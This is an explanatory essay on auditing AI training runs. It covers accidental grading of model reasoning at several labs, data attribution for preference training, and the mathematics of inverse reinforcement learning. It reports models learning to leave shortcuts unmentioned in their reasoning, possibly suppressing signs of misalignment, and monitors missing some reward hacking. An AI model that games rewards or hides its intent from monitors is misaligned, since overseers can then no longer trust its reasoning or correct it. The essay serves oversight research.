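Anthropic has said that it tries to keep reasoning away from its reward code, but its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) discloses that a technical error let reward code read Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. These episodes came from operating computers through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and maths environments. In some cases, the code passed the reasoning to preference models, which are learned graders. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons,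 but considers it plausible that it had some effect on the model's ability to keep secrets.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that this was at least the second independent incident. An earlier error had exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. One of the two checks Redwood proposes is to read 100 random samples of the exact text that reached the graders. If 8% of all such texts contain reasoning, the chance of missing it is about 1 in 4,000. If only 0.01% do, the chance of seeing even one case is about 1%.

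The other check is an experiment in which the auditor takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning, and runs the reward function again. If the reward changes by more than the grader's ordinary randomness, the grader depends on the reasoning, regardless of what is documented. The auditor can automate this for thousands of episodes without reading the code that connects the model to its graders. Redwood Research estimates that noticing the 8% error would have taken someone a few hours, and that a reasonably reliable process for catching faulty environments beforehand would have taken a couple of person-weeks.

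In the same piece, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning free of such pressure, since those models seemed quite willing to write down their intent to misbehave. But OpenAI had made the same kind of mistake. The models' behaviour did not reveal it, and OpenAI discovered it only later, after building a system to detect graded reasoning and running it on past training runs.

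### Effects too small to measure

Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's argument that accidentally grading its models' reasoning did little harm. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the episodes used to train GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI's two main pieces of evidence were that giving the grader access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on its scores, and that a measure of how well the models' reasoning supports monitoring stayed fairly constant over the affected stages. OpenAI also retrained GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found that this measure did not change.

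Redwood Research mostly agrees with OpenAI, but argues that the tests could have missed something important. Suppose the model mentions power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected episodes, and the grader penalizes only those episodes. They would make up 1.5% × 0.1% of all episodes, or 1.5 in 100,000. (The review prints 1.5e-4, which is ten times too high.) The model might learn to stop mentioning such goals while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, and neither of OpenAI's tests would detect the change.

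Whether so small a share could matter depends on the size of the run. Redwood Research guesses that GPT-5.4 Thinking's reinforcement learning may have covered ten trillion tokens, which would make 1.5 in 100,000 equal to 150 million tokens. In another scenario, the reasoning alters 1% of the affected grader's scores, and the share is 1.5 in 10,000, or 1.5 billion tokens. Redwood Research considers it plausible that 1.5 in 10,000 of a frontier run is more reinforcement learning than almost any published study of damage to monitoring has used. That comparison is less secure for the power-seeking scenario, which involves a tenth as much training under the corrected figure.

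The argument assumes that the effect of weak pressure accumulates in proportion to its strength. If reasoning accounts for one ten-thousandth of the spread in rewards (measured by standard deviation), then training on N episodes should change the reasoning about as much as training on N/10,000 episodes in which reasoning accounts for all the spread. This follows for a plain policy gradient with small steps, since the unrelated part of the reward averages out while the consistent part accumulates. Redwood Research knows of no strong evidence against this assumption, but notes that the teams running frontier training probably know much more.

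Detecting the same pressure by comparing graders is much harder. OpenAI found that graders with and without access to the reasoning agreed about as often as two versions of the blind grader with slightly different prompts. If those two versions disagree 3% of the time, an auditor would need roughly 520,000 gradings of each kind to tell a 3.1% disagreement rate from 3.0% at three standard errors. But in the power-seeking scenario, the effect is large wherever it occurs. An auditor who suspected it could insert a sentence about seeking power into a few dozen ordinary transcripts, regrade them, and see the scores fall, though it is difficult to know which sentence to try.

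OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning, and all but one affected more samples than the accident did in any released model. Several properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, did not change. Redwood Research finds this compelling for the properties OpenAI measured, but expects other properties, such as how often a model admits to bad intentions, to change at different speeds. It judges that OpenAI's evidence removes about 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised, and that there is perhaps a 3% chance that the training suppressed signs of misalignment. OpenAI staff told Redwood Research that they thought the power-seeking scenario was unlikely but could not share their reasons.

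### A run in which the shortcuts went quiet

Google found a clearer effect in a small training run, separate from any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, October 2026) describes the run, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

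These figures measure different things. If shortcuts became 26% more common, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the 100 and about 80 of the 126, so mentioned shortcuts fell by only 10%, while unmentioned ones rose from 11 to 46. Most of the 61% drop would then reflect a change in how the model wrote about its shortcuts. A developer who watched only a chart of suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty was working.

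The causal evidence is better here than in the goblin case because Google could compare the run with a similar one. In that second run, the grader no longer had access to the reasoning, and the amount the model wrote about shortcuts stayed roughly constant. But this is only one pair of runs, which may have differed in other ways, and the comparison Cheng quotes covers what the model wrote, not how many shortcuts it took.

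### Tracing a regression to preference pairs

Some runs have no grader at all. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the developers supply pairs of answers to the same prompt and mark one of each pair as preferred. For a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻, the loss is

−log σ(β[Δ(y⁺) − Δ(y⁻)])

where Δ(y) is log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x) and σ is the logistic function. The run makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. If the preferred answer is longer, has more bold text and complies with a dubious request, nothing in the formula indicates which of these the model should learn. The dataset takes the place of the grader, and an auditor has to work out what hundreds of thousands of pairs reward in combination.

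In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried this on Dolci, a public dataset of about 260,000 pairs that the research institute Ai2 uses to train its Olmo models. Most of the team work at Goodfire, an interpretability company that is building the method into a commercial product. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. The procedure has four main steps.

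1. Group features that tend to be active together, so that each group stands for a broader concept such as refusal or religious language.
2. Group the pairs by the concepts that appear in either answer, ignoring which answer the developers preferred.
3. For each pair, score a feature +1 if it appears only in the preferred answer and −1 if it appears only in the rejected one, then average over the features in the concept.
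4. Compare the average score inside each group of pairs with the average outside it. This removes dataset-wide effects, such as preferred answers being longer and so activating more features.

The method predicts what training will strengthen or suppress. Bhalla and colleagues then trained Llama-3.1-8B on the data and compared its answers before and after. The predictions explained 90% of the variance in the actual changes (R² = 0.9). A second version, which looks for behaviour tied to particular kinds of prompt, explained only 58% (R² = 0.58), partly because many of the clusters it finds make up only about 0.1% of the data. The test prompts came from Dolci itself, so these figures measure how well the method predicts behaviour on familiar prompts.

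One correct prediction was that DPO would weaken the models' refusals. After training, they complied with more harmful requests, although their general capabilities improved. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* gives an example of a preference pair responsible for this change. The prompt sets up a fictional world without ethics and asks for help finding a dealer who can supply a substance in discreet packaging. The preferred answer complies, while the rejected answer refuses.

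The method also revealed behaviors nobody had thought to test for. The trained model praised users for nonsensical physics theories and offered links on sensitive topics that were almost always invented. It had also become enthusiastic about writing fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish.

Finding training examples that match a predicted change does not prove that they caused it. Goodfire's earlier study, *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, tested for causation by retraining OLMo 2 7B. After DPO, the model complied with some harmful requests if they included a formatting instruction such as a word limit, but refused them without it. The researchers averaged the difference in internal activity between complying and refusing answers to get a direction, then ranked all 378,000 training pairs by how closely the difference between their two answers aligned with it. They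 edited the data and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint.

| Change to the training data | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 63% |
| Swap the preferred and rejected labels on those pairs | 78% |
| Remove answers from 4 of the 20 models that had generated the data | 84% |

The first row is good evidence that the flagged pairs, 8% of the dataset, caused much of the behaviour. The second row is harder to interpret, because swapped labels also train the model to refuse. The third row shows that knowing where data came from is useful, since a list of four models had a larger effect than a ranking of every pair.

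For the newer models, Bhalla and colleagues had most success subtracting a score for the unwanted concept from the reward. This correction fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, without making them refuse harmless ones. It works well as a fix, but it is weaker evidence about the cause than removing data, because a strong enough correction can teach the model to refuse more than the original data taught it to comply.

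Interventions reduced all four of the narrower habits that the researchers targeted, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant. After the researchers filtered the dubious fan fiction out of the preference data, DPO still made the model more likely to write it. They then found a much larger cluster of these stories in the supervised data from the previous stage, and they suspect that DPO amplified a habit the model had already learned. An auditor who looked only at the preference stage would have missed this possible explanation for why the filtering failed.

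Ai2 (2026) attributes the success of this work to its open pipeline. Ai2 publishes the individual preferred and rejected answers, the intermediate checkpoints, the training recipes and the evaluation suite. Leon Bergen of Goodfire says this let the team change one component and measure the effect against Ai2's official checkpoints, without guessing which part of the pipeline was responsible. Ai2 says that Goodfire traced only part of the safety regression to particular examples.

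### The logs an auditor needs

Most developers will not publish their whole pipeline, but these cases suggest which records an auditor should ask for.

The first is the score from each component of the reward, before and after any normalisation. OpenAI could compare outputs with and without goblins because it could look at the Nerdy reward on its own. Suppose the total reward is 1 or 0 for correctness plus a style score with a standard deviation of 0.03, and that mentioning goblins adds 0.02 to the style score. If half the answers are correct, an auditor would need about 11,000 answers with the word and as many without to detect this effect in the total at three standard errors, but only about 40 of each to detect it in the style score. Without separate scores, an auditor might have to use indirect methods such as regression on gradients.

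The log should also hold the exact text each grader received and the grader's version and instructions. In the Anthropic and OpenAI cases, a description of what the grader was supposed to see would have been wrong. If the log also keeps the model's reasoning, a program can search every grader input for passages copied from it. This could find an error affecting 0.01% of episodes, which a person reading 100 samples would almost certainly miss. An auditor with access to the grader can also regrade stored inputs to check that the recorded scores are genuine.

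Sampled outputs need to include ones that scored badly as well as ones that scored well, since a paired comparison requires both. They are also worth keeping after training ends, because an auditor may later need to count something nobody thought to measure at the time, such as mentions of pigeons in 2025. Automated monitors can help review large numbers of outputs, but they miss some kinds of reward hacking. When Anthropic tested a key component of its training monitor on realistic examples of reward hacking, the component caught about 90% of them, but it did not reliably catch a model that stated a wrong answer so confidently that the grader accepted it.

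Finally, each training example should carry a record of its origin, including the model that wrote it and the rewards that had shaped that model. OpenAI found goblins in the data for GPT-5.5 that may have come from a reward in an earlier run. Anthropic describes a longer chain, in which Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of older Claude models. Those models had learned from transcripts of still older ones, going back to models with some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. That incentive would not appear in any reward log from Mythos Preview's own run.

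## Different rewards that lead to the same behaviour

An auditor who cannot get the reward logs may still be able to query the finished model and use inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) to infer a reward from its behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) describes all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal.

Any behaviour is consistent with many rewards. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out, one of them is the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy is optimal under it. Many remain even if that one is excluded. If an agent always takes the same action in a given state, a reward of 1 for that action and 0 for all others explains its behaviour, and so does a reward of 1,000 for that action and 0 for all others. Ng and Russell propose picking the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives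 by the widest margin. This gives a definite answer, but an auditor has no reason to think that the developers chose their reward that way.

The ambiguity is harmless to someone who only wants to copy the behaviour. But Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that predicting what an agent will do in a changed environment may require the specific reward. An auditor's aim is closer to this kind of prediction.

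### Potential shaping

Some rewards look different but agree about the best behaviour in every possible environment. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied the main way of constructing them, which is potential shaping. Give each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Over a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted additions are

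[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᵀ⁻¹[γΦ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these terms cancel and the sum reduces to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). The first term is zero if the task ends in a state with zero potential, and it tends to zero if the task never ends, γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded. The agent cannot influence the remaining term, −Φ(s₀), so the ranking of policies stays the same.

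Suppose an agent can reach its goal through state X or state Y, with γ = 0.9. Let the potentials be 2 at the start, 10 at X, and 0 at both Y and the goal.

| Route | Original rewards | Return | Shaped rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through X | 0, then 10 | 9 | 7, then 0 | 7 |
| Through Y | 5, then 4 | 8.6 | 3, then 4 | 6.6 |

Both returns fall by 2, so the route through X stays 0.4 ahead. But the agent is rewarded for the second step of that route under the original reward and for the first step under the shaped reward, so two auditors could describe the agent's goal quite differently.

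Ng and colleagues also prove that, without further assumptions about the environment, any addition to the reward that does not have this form can make a worse policy optimal. They trace some well-known bugs in hand-designed bonuses to such additions. For example, if a program gives a bonus for entering a state and deducts nothing for leaving it, the agent may get the most reward by going in and out of it forever.

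The telescoping sum depends only on the endpoints, like the climb along a path when an update field is a gradient. *Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) makes the analogy exact by treating the shaping term as a discounted gradient of Φ. It also shows that the converse still holds when some moves are known to be impossible, provided that wherever two next states are possible, different actions can lead to them. Single-turn text generation meets this condition, because each token leads to a different text.

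Even with training records, an auditor may be unable to tell which reward was used. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* considers learners that keep an estimate of each action's value. For these learners, adding shaping based on a potential Φ to the reward produces the same updates throughout learning as adding Φ to the initial estimates. An auditor who had every update but not the initial estimates could not tell which the developers had done.

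### Policies that choose at random

A strictly optimal policy usually takes one action in each state, which shows that the action is best but not by how much. Random choices carry more information. Cao and colleagues study an agent that maximises its reward plus β times its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over its actions. Let V(s) be the highest value it can achieve from state s, including the entropy bonuses, and let Q(s, a) be the reward for action a plus the discounted value of what follows. The best policy is then

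π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

r(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ E[v(s′)]

By Theorem 1 of the paper, v can be any function of the state, and each choice gives exactly one reward for which π is the best policy and v is its value function. Every v works because the true values under this reward must equal v. The equation for V implies that the largest excess of the true value over v, across all states, is at most γ times itself. Since γ is below 1, this excess cannot be positive, and a matching argument shows that the true values are never below v.

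Counting parameters gives the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy has only n(k − 1) independent probabilities, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state. With three states and four actions, the auditor would have to recover 12 rewards from 9 independent probabilities.

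Setting v to zero gives r = β log π, the starting point of *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025). Any policy that gives every action some probability is optimal for the logarithm of its own probabilities, so an auditor can always find a reward that fits perfectly. The fit is therefore no evidence that the run had a reward, since a model trained with an update rule that has no objective would fit just as well.

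### Using two discount factors or two environments

The values v(s) are free because a policy does not show how much of an action's value comes from its immediate reward and how much from later rewards. Suppose an agent can go right for no reward, or go left for a reward of u immediately and z one step later. With γ = 0.9, its action probabilities determine only the sum u + 0.9z. If this sum is 0.9, the left branch may give a reward of 0.9 immediately or 1 one step later. Observing a second agent with the same reward but γ = 0.5 would distinguish these two cases, since it would value the left branch at 0.9 in the first and 0.5 in the second.

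Cao and colleagues generalise this to two agents that share a reward but have different discount factors, γ and γ̃, or different environments. Each policy is consistent with a family of rewards, and the true reward belongs to both families. They call the pair value-distinguishing if the equation

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant. If so, the two policies together determine the reward up to an added constant. The equation must hold nk times and has only 2n unknowns, so the condition is usually met when the agents' actions have sufficiently varied effects. It fails if actions have no effect on the next state, because both sides then depend only on s and w̃ can adjust to match any w.

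The two settings also need to be different enough to measure. In the example with left and right branches, the auditor finds z by dividing the difference between the two agents' preferences by the difference between their discount factors. If the discount factors were 0.9 and 0.89, an error of 0.01 in one preference would change the estimate of z by 1.

In practice, an auditor would need a second model that the developers trained with the same reward but a different discount factor or environment. Some developers train such models when testing their settings, and those runs would be worth requesting.

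### How the assumed agent affects the answer

Every IRL method relies on a model of how the agent turns rewards into behaviour. Skalse and Abate work out what each of the three most common models leaves undetermined about the reward. The first assumes that the agent acts optimally. The second, the Boltzmann-rational model, makes an action's probability proportional to exp(Q*/β), where Q* is the action's value if the agent behaves optimally afterwards. In the third, the maximum-entropy model that Cao and colleagues use, the agent allows for its own later randomness.

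| Assumed agent | Changes to the reward that leave its policy the same | Does the policy fix the ranking of all policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Any that preserve the best actions in every state | No, except in special cases |
| Boltzmann-rational | Potential shaping and redistribution across next states | Yes |
| Maximum-entropy | Potential shaping and redistribution across next states | Yes |

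Redistribution moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. Suppose a model calls a search tool that succeeds half the time. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure averages 0.5, and so does a reward of 3 for success and −2 for failure. The model would behave the same under both. If the tool's success rate rose to 60%, the averages would be 0.6 and 1.0. A model that could earn 0.8 by answering from memory should then use the tool only under the second reward.

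So a recovered reward is reliable in the environment where the agent learned it but may fail elsewhere. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means they rank all policies identically. They prove that after any change to the environment's transition probabilities, however slight, some of the rewards consistent with a given policy are a distance of 1 apart. The same is true of any change to the discount factor, unless actions never affect what happens next.

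If the auditor assumes the wrong value of β in either of the random models, this only rescales the inferred reward, so the ranking of policies stays the same. But if the auditor assumes a slightly wrong discount factor or transition probability, there is no guarantee under any of the three models that the error will be below 0.5.

For example, suppose an option costs 991 now and pays 1,000 at the next step. An agent with γ = 0.99 values it at −1 and slightly prefers to do nothing. An auditor who knows about the later payment but assumes γ = 0.98 would infer a cost of 981. With that cost, the option would be worth 9 at the agent's real discount factor, so the auditor would wrongly predict that the agent takes it. The error is large because the large delayed payment magnifies a small mistake in γ. The theorem covers the worst case, and modest rewards would usually lead to smaller errors.

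The auditor may also be wrong to assume any fixed discount factor. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, consider agents that weight a reward t steps away by something other than γᵗ. In one example, the agent divides that reward by 1 + t. Buying a gym membership gives a reward of −1, exercising on the next step gives −16, and the benefit one step later is 30, so the plan is initially worth −1 − 8 + 10 = 1. Once the agent has bought the membership, exercising is worth −16 + 15 = −1, so it goes home instead. Skalse and Abate prove that IRL generally cannot recover enough about the reward of an agent that discounts non-exponentially to identify the right optimal policy. The result also covers agents that count only the rewards within a fixed number of steps.

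### The log-ratio formula for language models

Fine-tuning usually penalises distance from a reference model instead of rewarding entropy. Adamczyk, Arriojas and colleagues (2022), in *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, restate the theorem for this case, with log(π/π_ref) in place of log π. If the whole answer y counts as one action, nothing follows it and the only value left is that of the prompt x:

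r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + v(x)

This is the inverse of a formula from the discussion of KL penalties, in which the best policy is proportional to π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the first answer's weight by e², or about 7.39, and leaves the other weights unchanged. Dividing the resulting weights of 3.69, 0.3 and 0.2 by their sum gives the probabilities in the table.

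| Answer | Reference | Trained | β log(π/π_ref) | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.283 | 1 |
| Second | 0.3 | 0.072 | −0.717 | 0 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.048 | −0.717 | 0 |

The auditor recovers the differences between rewards exactly. The first answer's reward is 1 higher than the rewards of the other two, which are equal. The common offset of 0.717 is v(x), and the auditor cannot recover it, because rewards of 6, 5 and 5 would have produced the same policy. Each prompt has its own offset, so the auditor cannot tell whether a good answer to one prompt received a higher reward than a good answer to another.

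An auditor who doesn't know β also can't recover the scale of the reward, because only r/β is identifiable from behaviour. If they guessed β = 1, they would find a difference of 2, because that difference would lead to the same model.

The formula needs the correct reference model. If the auditor ignored it and used β log π, the second answer's reward would appear 0.2 higher than the third's, although both were zero. A lemma by Adamczyk and colleagues implies that using the wrong reference shifts the recovered reward by β times the log-ratio of the true reference to the assumed one. An auditor who mistook an earlier checkpoint for the reference would wrongly credit the reward for habits the model learned between that checkpoint and the true reference.

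The auditor also has to assume the right penalty. With the K3 estimator in the loss, the effective penalty is on KL(π_ref‖π), and the optimal policy takes a different form. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, equal reference probabilities and β = 0.1, the log-ratio formula would give a gap of about 0.27 between the best and middle answers and about 0.07 between the middle and worst, when both gaps were really 0.5. The auditor would conclude that the middle answer was hardly better than the worst one, and could not detect the mistake from the fit.

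### Credit for individual tokens

Developers sometimes reward the steps of an answer as well as its result, and an auditor may want to know whether they did so in a particular run. Suppose a model answers "391" in two tokens, "39" and "1". The model could receive the whole reward after the second token, or part of it after each token.

| Tokens | Reward at the end | Reward in instalments |
|---|---|---|
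| "39", then "1" | 0, then 1 | 0.6, then 0.4 |
| "39", then "2" | 0, then 0 | 0.6, then −0.6 |
| "40", then "1" | 0, then 0 | 0, then 0 |

The two schemes differ by potential shaping with γ = 1 and a potential of 0.6 on the text "39". Every complete answer has the same total, so the best policy under a KL penalty on whole answers is the same. The token-level version of the log-ratio formula is

r(s, a) = β log(π(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)) + v(s) − v(s′)

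and v is free for every partial answer. The auditor could set v to zero and report the log-ratio of each token as its reward. This is a legitimate way to divide the total, but the model's behaviour does not show that the developers divided it that way.

For tasks of fixed length, Cao and colleagues prove that behaviour can determine an unchanging reward up to a constant only if the agent can reach every state from the start in the same number of steps. Text does not meet this condition, which helps explain why it is a hard case. It grows by one token at a time, so the model can reach "39" only after one step and "391" only after two. Comparing runs with two discount factors reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it. For two-token answers, the condition on w and w̃ leaves one free number for the prompt and one shared by all the opening tokens, and longer answers leave more free numbers.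 With a single run, two-token answers would leave a separate number for each opening token.

GRPO usually uses only the total reward, so how that reward is divided among tokens makes no difference. The division does matter in runs that discount later tokens or give each token its own weight.

### Tasks with several turns

When a model talks to a user or calls a tool, the next state depends partly on a reply that it does not control. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive an identity that shows what this does to the formula. Adapted to a reference model, and with γ = 1, it reads

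β Σ log(π/π_ref) = total reward − V(prompt) − luck

where the sum covers the model's own tokens. The luck term adds up, over all the replies, how much better the resulting state was than the model could have expected. In a single answer there are no replies and no luck, so the log-ratio recovers the total reward up to the prompt's offset.

When a transcript includes replies to the model, the sum of log-ratios no longer reflects differences in reward. Suppose a model can look up a record or guess, and half of all lookups find the record. A successful lookup earns 1 and a failed one earns 0. Training makes lookups more likely if they earn more on average than guesses, but it doesn't change what the model writes after the lookup, because that text doesn't affect the reward. The sum of log-ratios is therefore the same for a successful lookup and a failed one, even though their rewards differ.

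The auditor can also learn more about the reward by comparing training runs in different environments. Suppose the developers trained the model twice with the same reward, with lookups succeeding 50% of the time in the first run and 80% in the second. From the log-ratios, the auditor finds that a lookup is worth 0.3 more than a guess on average in the first run and 0.6 more in the second. Solving the two equations gives a value of 0.8 more than a guess for a successful lookup and 0.2 less for a failed one. Changing the success rate after training would not give the same information, because the model's probabilities reflect the rate it trained with.

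Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compare two ways of fitting a reward to a limited set of transcripts. Maximum likelihood chooses the reward whose best policy makes the transcripts most probable. The standard min-max method chooses the reward under which the observed behaviour falls least short of the best possible. The two are equivalent when the environment is deterministic, as in single-turn generation. With random replies, they agree only as the amount of data grows without limit, because luck does not average out exactly in a finite sample. Random replies also make maximum likelihood harder to optimise, while the min-max method stays convex if the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

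If the auditor allows any reward of the form β log π, both methods amount to imitating the transcripts, so IRL adds no information about the reward beyond what is already in the policy. IRL is more informative when the auditor can restrict the candidate rewards, for instance to weighted sums of correctness and length. For such sums, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the squared error in the weights shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n transcripts, except in combinations of weights that do not affect behaviour. The restriction has to come from other evidence, such as the code.

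### What behaviour across prompts can reveal

An auditor cannot compare absolute rewards between prompts because of the offset v(x), but the strength of the training signal can still leave a pattern. For example, a run might maximise h(p) − β KL(π‖π_ref) for each question, where p is the probability of a correct answer and h depends on the algorithm, as derived earlier.

For any given p, the policy with the smallest KL keeps the correct answers in the same proportions as the reference model does, and likewise the wrong ones. Its KL is

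p log(p/p_ref) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − p_ref))

Write logit p for the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)). The derivative of the KL with respect to p is then logit p − logit p_ref. At the optimum, a small change in p must gain as much from h as it loses to the penalty, so

logit p − logit p_ref = h′(p)/β

In the example with three answers, the log-odds of the first rose from 0 to 2, which is 1/β.

REINFORCE has h′ = 1, so it shifts the log-odds of every question by the same amount. The objective log p has h′ = 1/p, so it shifts hard questions more. The table shows both optima for β = 1.

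| Reference success rate | Final rate, REINFORCE | Shift | Final rate, log p | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.027 | 1 | 0.276 | 3.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.232 | 1 | 0.476 | 2.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 1 | 0.782 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.961 | 1 | 0.962 | 1.04 |

The two objectives have almost the same effect on easy questions but very different effects on hard ones. An auditor with both models could sample answers to many questions, estimate p and p_ref for each, and plot the shift in log-odds against p. A flat line would point to REINFORCE, while a curve proportional to 1/p would point to log p. This is feasible even for hard questions, since with 1,000 samples at a success rate of 0.01, the standard error of the log-odds is about 0.32, which is small compared with the gap between 1 and 3.63.

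GRPO's large-group weight of 1/√(p(1 − p)) gives a less regular pattern. With β = 1, a question that starts at 0.1 settles at 0.45, as found earlier, which is a shift of 2. For a question that starts at 0.5, the weight exceeds the penalty at every p below 1, so the success rate keeps rising towards 1. Smaller groups reduce the weight near p = 1, so the success rate would settle at a value below 1.

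The plot determines h′(p)/β only at the success rates that occur, and only if a correct answer earned the same reward on every question. A REINFORCE run would end with the same success rates as the log p run if it gave a reward of 3.63 for correct answers to questions with a starting success rate of 0.01, 2.10 for those starting at 0.1, and so on down the table. The log-ratio formula would also give these per-question rewards for the log p run. A second run with β = 2 would distinguish the two, because questions starting at 0.01 would end at about 0.058 with the per-question rewards and 0.167 with log p.

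### Conditions that real runs break

The derivation assumes that training has fully converged and that the policy is flexible enough to reach the best probabilities for each question independently. It also assumes right-or-wrong rewards and a penalty whose gradient equals that of KL(π‖π_ref) over whole answers.

A converged run may still leave no visible pattern if β is small. With β = 0.04, the shift under REINFORCE is 25, so a question with an initial success rate of 0.01 ends with about one wrong answer in 700 million. Under log p, the final success rate is also almost 1, so 1/p is almost 1 and the two objectives give nearly the same shift.

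Most runs stop long before they converge. In Mroueh's experiment, for example, training raised the log-odds of the average success rate by about 0.8. Reaching GRPO's large-group optimum at the same β would require raising the log-odds of success by at least 20 on every question that the reference model sometimes gets right.

Shared parameters can make one objective look like another. Suppose a model is trained to maximise log p, with a penalty of β = 1, on two questions whose reference success rates are 0.01 and 0.5. Suppose also that its only parameter shifts the log-odds of both by the same amount. The best single shift is about 3.5. An auditor would see the same shift on both questions and report REINFORCE with β = 0.28, which is wrong about both the objective and the penalty.

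Stopping early can also change the shape of the plot. If each question has its own parameter for its log-odds, a short run with plain gradient steps shifts the log-odds in proportion to h′(p)·p(1 − p). Under REINFORCE, this shift is about 25 times as large at p = 0.5 as at p = 0.01. An auditor who applied the formula for a converged run would conclude that the objective gave gains at p = 0.5 about 25 times as much weight as gains at p = 0.01, when it weighted them equally.

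## Recovering the reward from checkpoints and gradients

An auditor who has checkpoints can study individual updates without assuming that training converged, because each update reflects the objective's gradient at the time. Suppose a model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and another 50% of the time, and that each question has its own parameter for its log-odds. A gradient step on p, the probability of a correct answer, moves the two parameters in the ratio 0.09 to 0.25, while a step on log p moves them in the ratio 0.9 to 0.5. Without a KL penalty, both objectives would eventually produce a model that answers both questions correctly every time, so the auditor could distinguish them from a single early update but not from the finished models.

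Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, turn this idea into an algorithm called LOGEL. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as correctness, length and a style score, with unknown weights w. For each feature, the auditor samples from a checkpoint and estimates the gradient of the feature's expected total, using the policy-gradient identity with the feature in place of the reward. Let G_t be the matrix whose columns are these gradients at checkpoint t. If the run takes plain gradient steps with learning rate α_t, then

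θ_{t+1} − θ_t = α_t G_t w

Only w is unknown, and the least-squares solution is

ŵ = (Σ α_t² G_tᵀG_t)⁻¹ Σ α_t G_tᵀ(θ_{t+1} − θ_t)

The inverse exists if no combination of the features has a zero gradient at every checkpoint. Ramponi and colleagues state a stronger condition, that the sum of the matrices α_t G_t has full rank. Their condition is sufficient but not necessary, because gradients from different checkpoints can cancel in the sum.

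### Features that push in nearly the same direction

Even when the inverse exists, a small error in the update can greatly change the estimated weights. Suppose a model has two parameters, the learning rate is 1, and the gradients of two features are (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). If the true weights are (1, 1), the update is (2, 0.1). An error of 0.05 in the second coordinate makes it (2, 0.15), and the estimated weights become (0.5, 1.5). The auditor would report that the run weighted the second feature three times as heavily as the first, when the true weights were equal. The estimated weights still sum to 2, so the auditor can trust the total but not the split between features.

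A checkpoint at which the features' gradients point in different directions solves the problem. If the gradients later become (1, 0) and (0, 1), the auditor might correctly measure the update there as (1, 1). Fitting both updates together then gives weights of 0.998 and 1.003, despite the error in measuring the first update.

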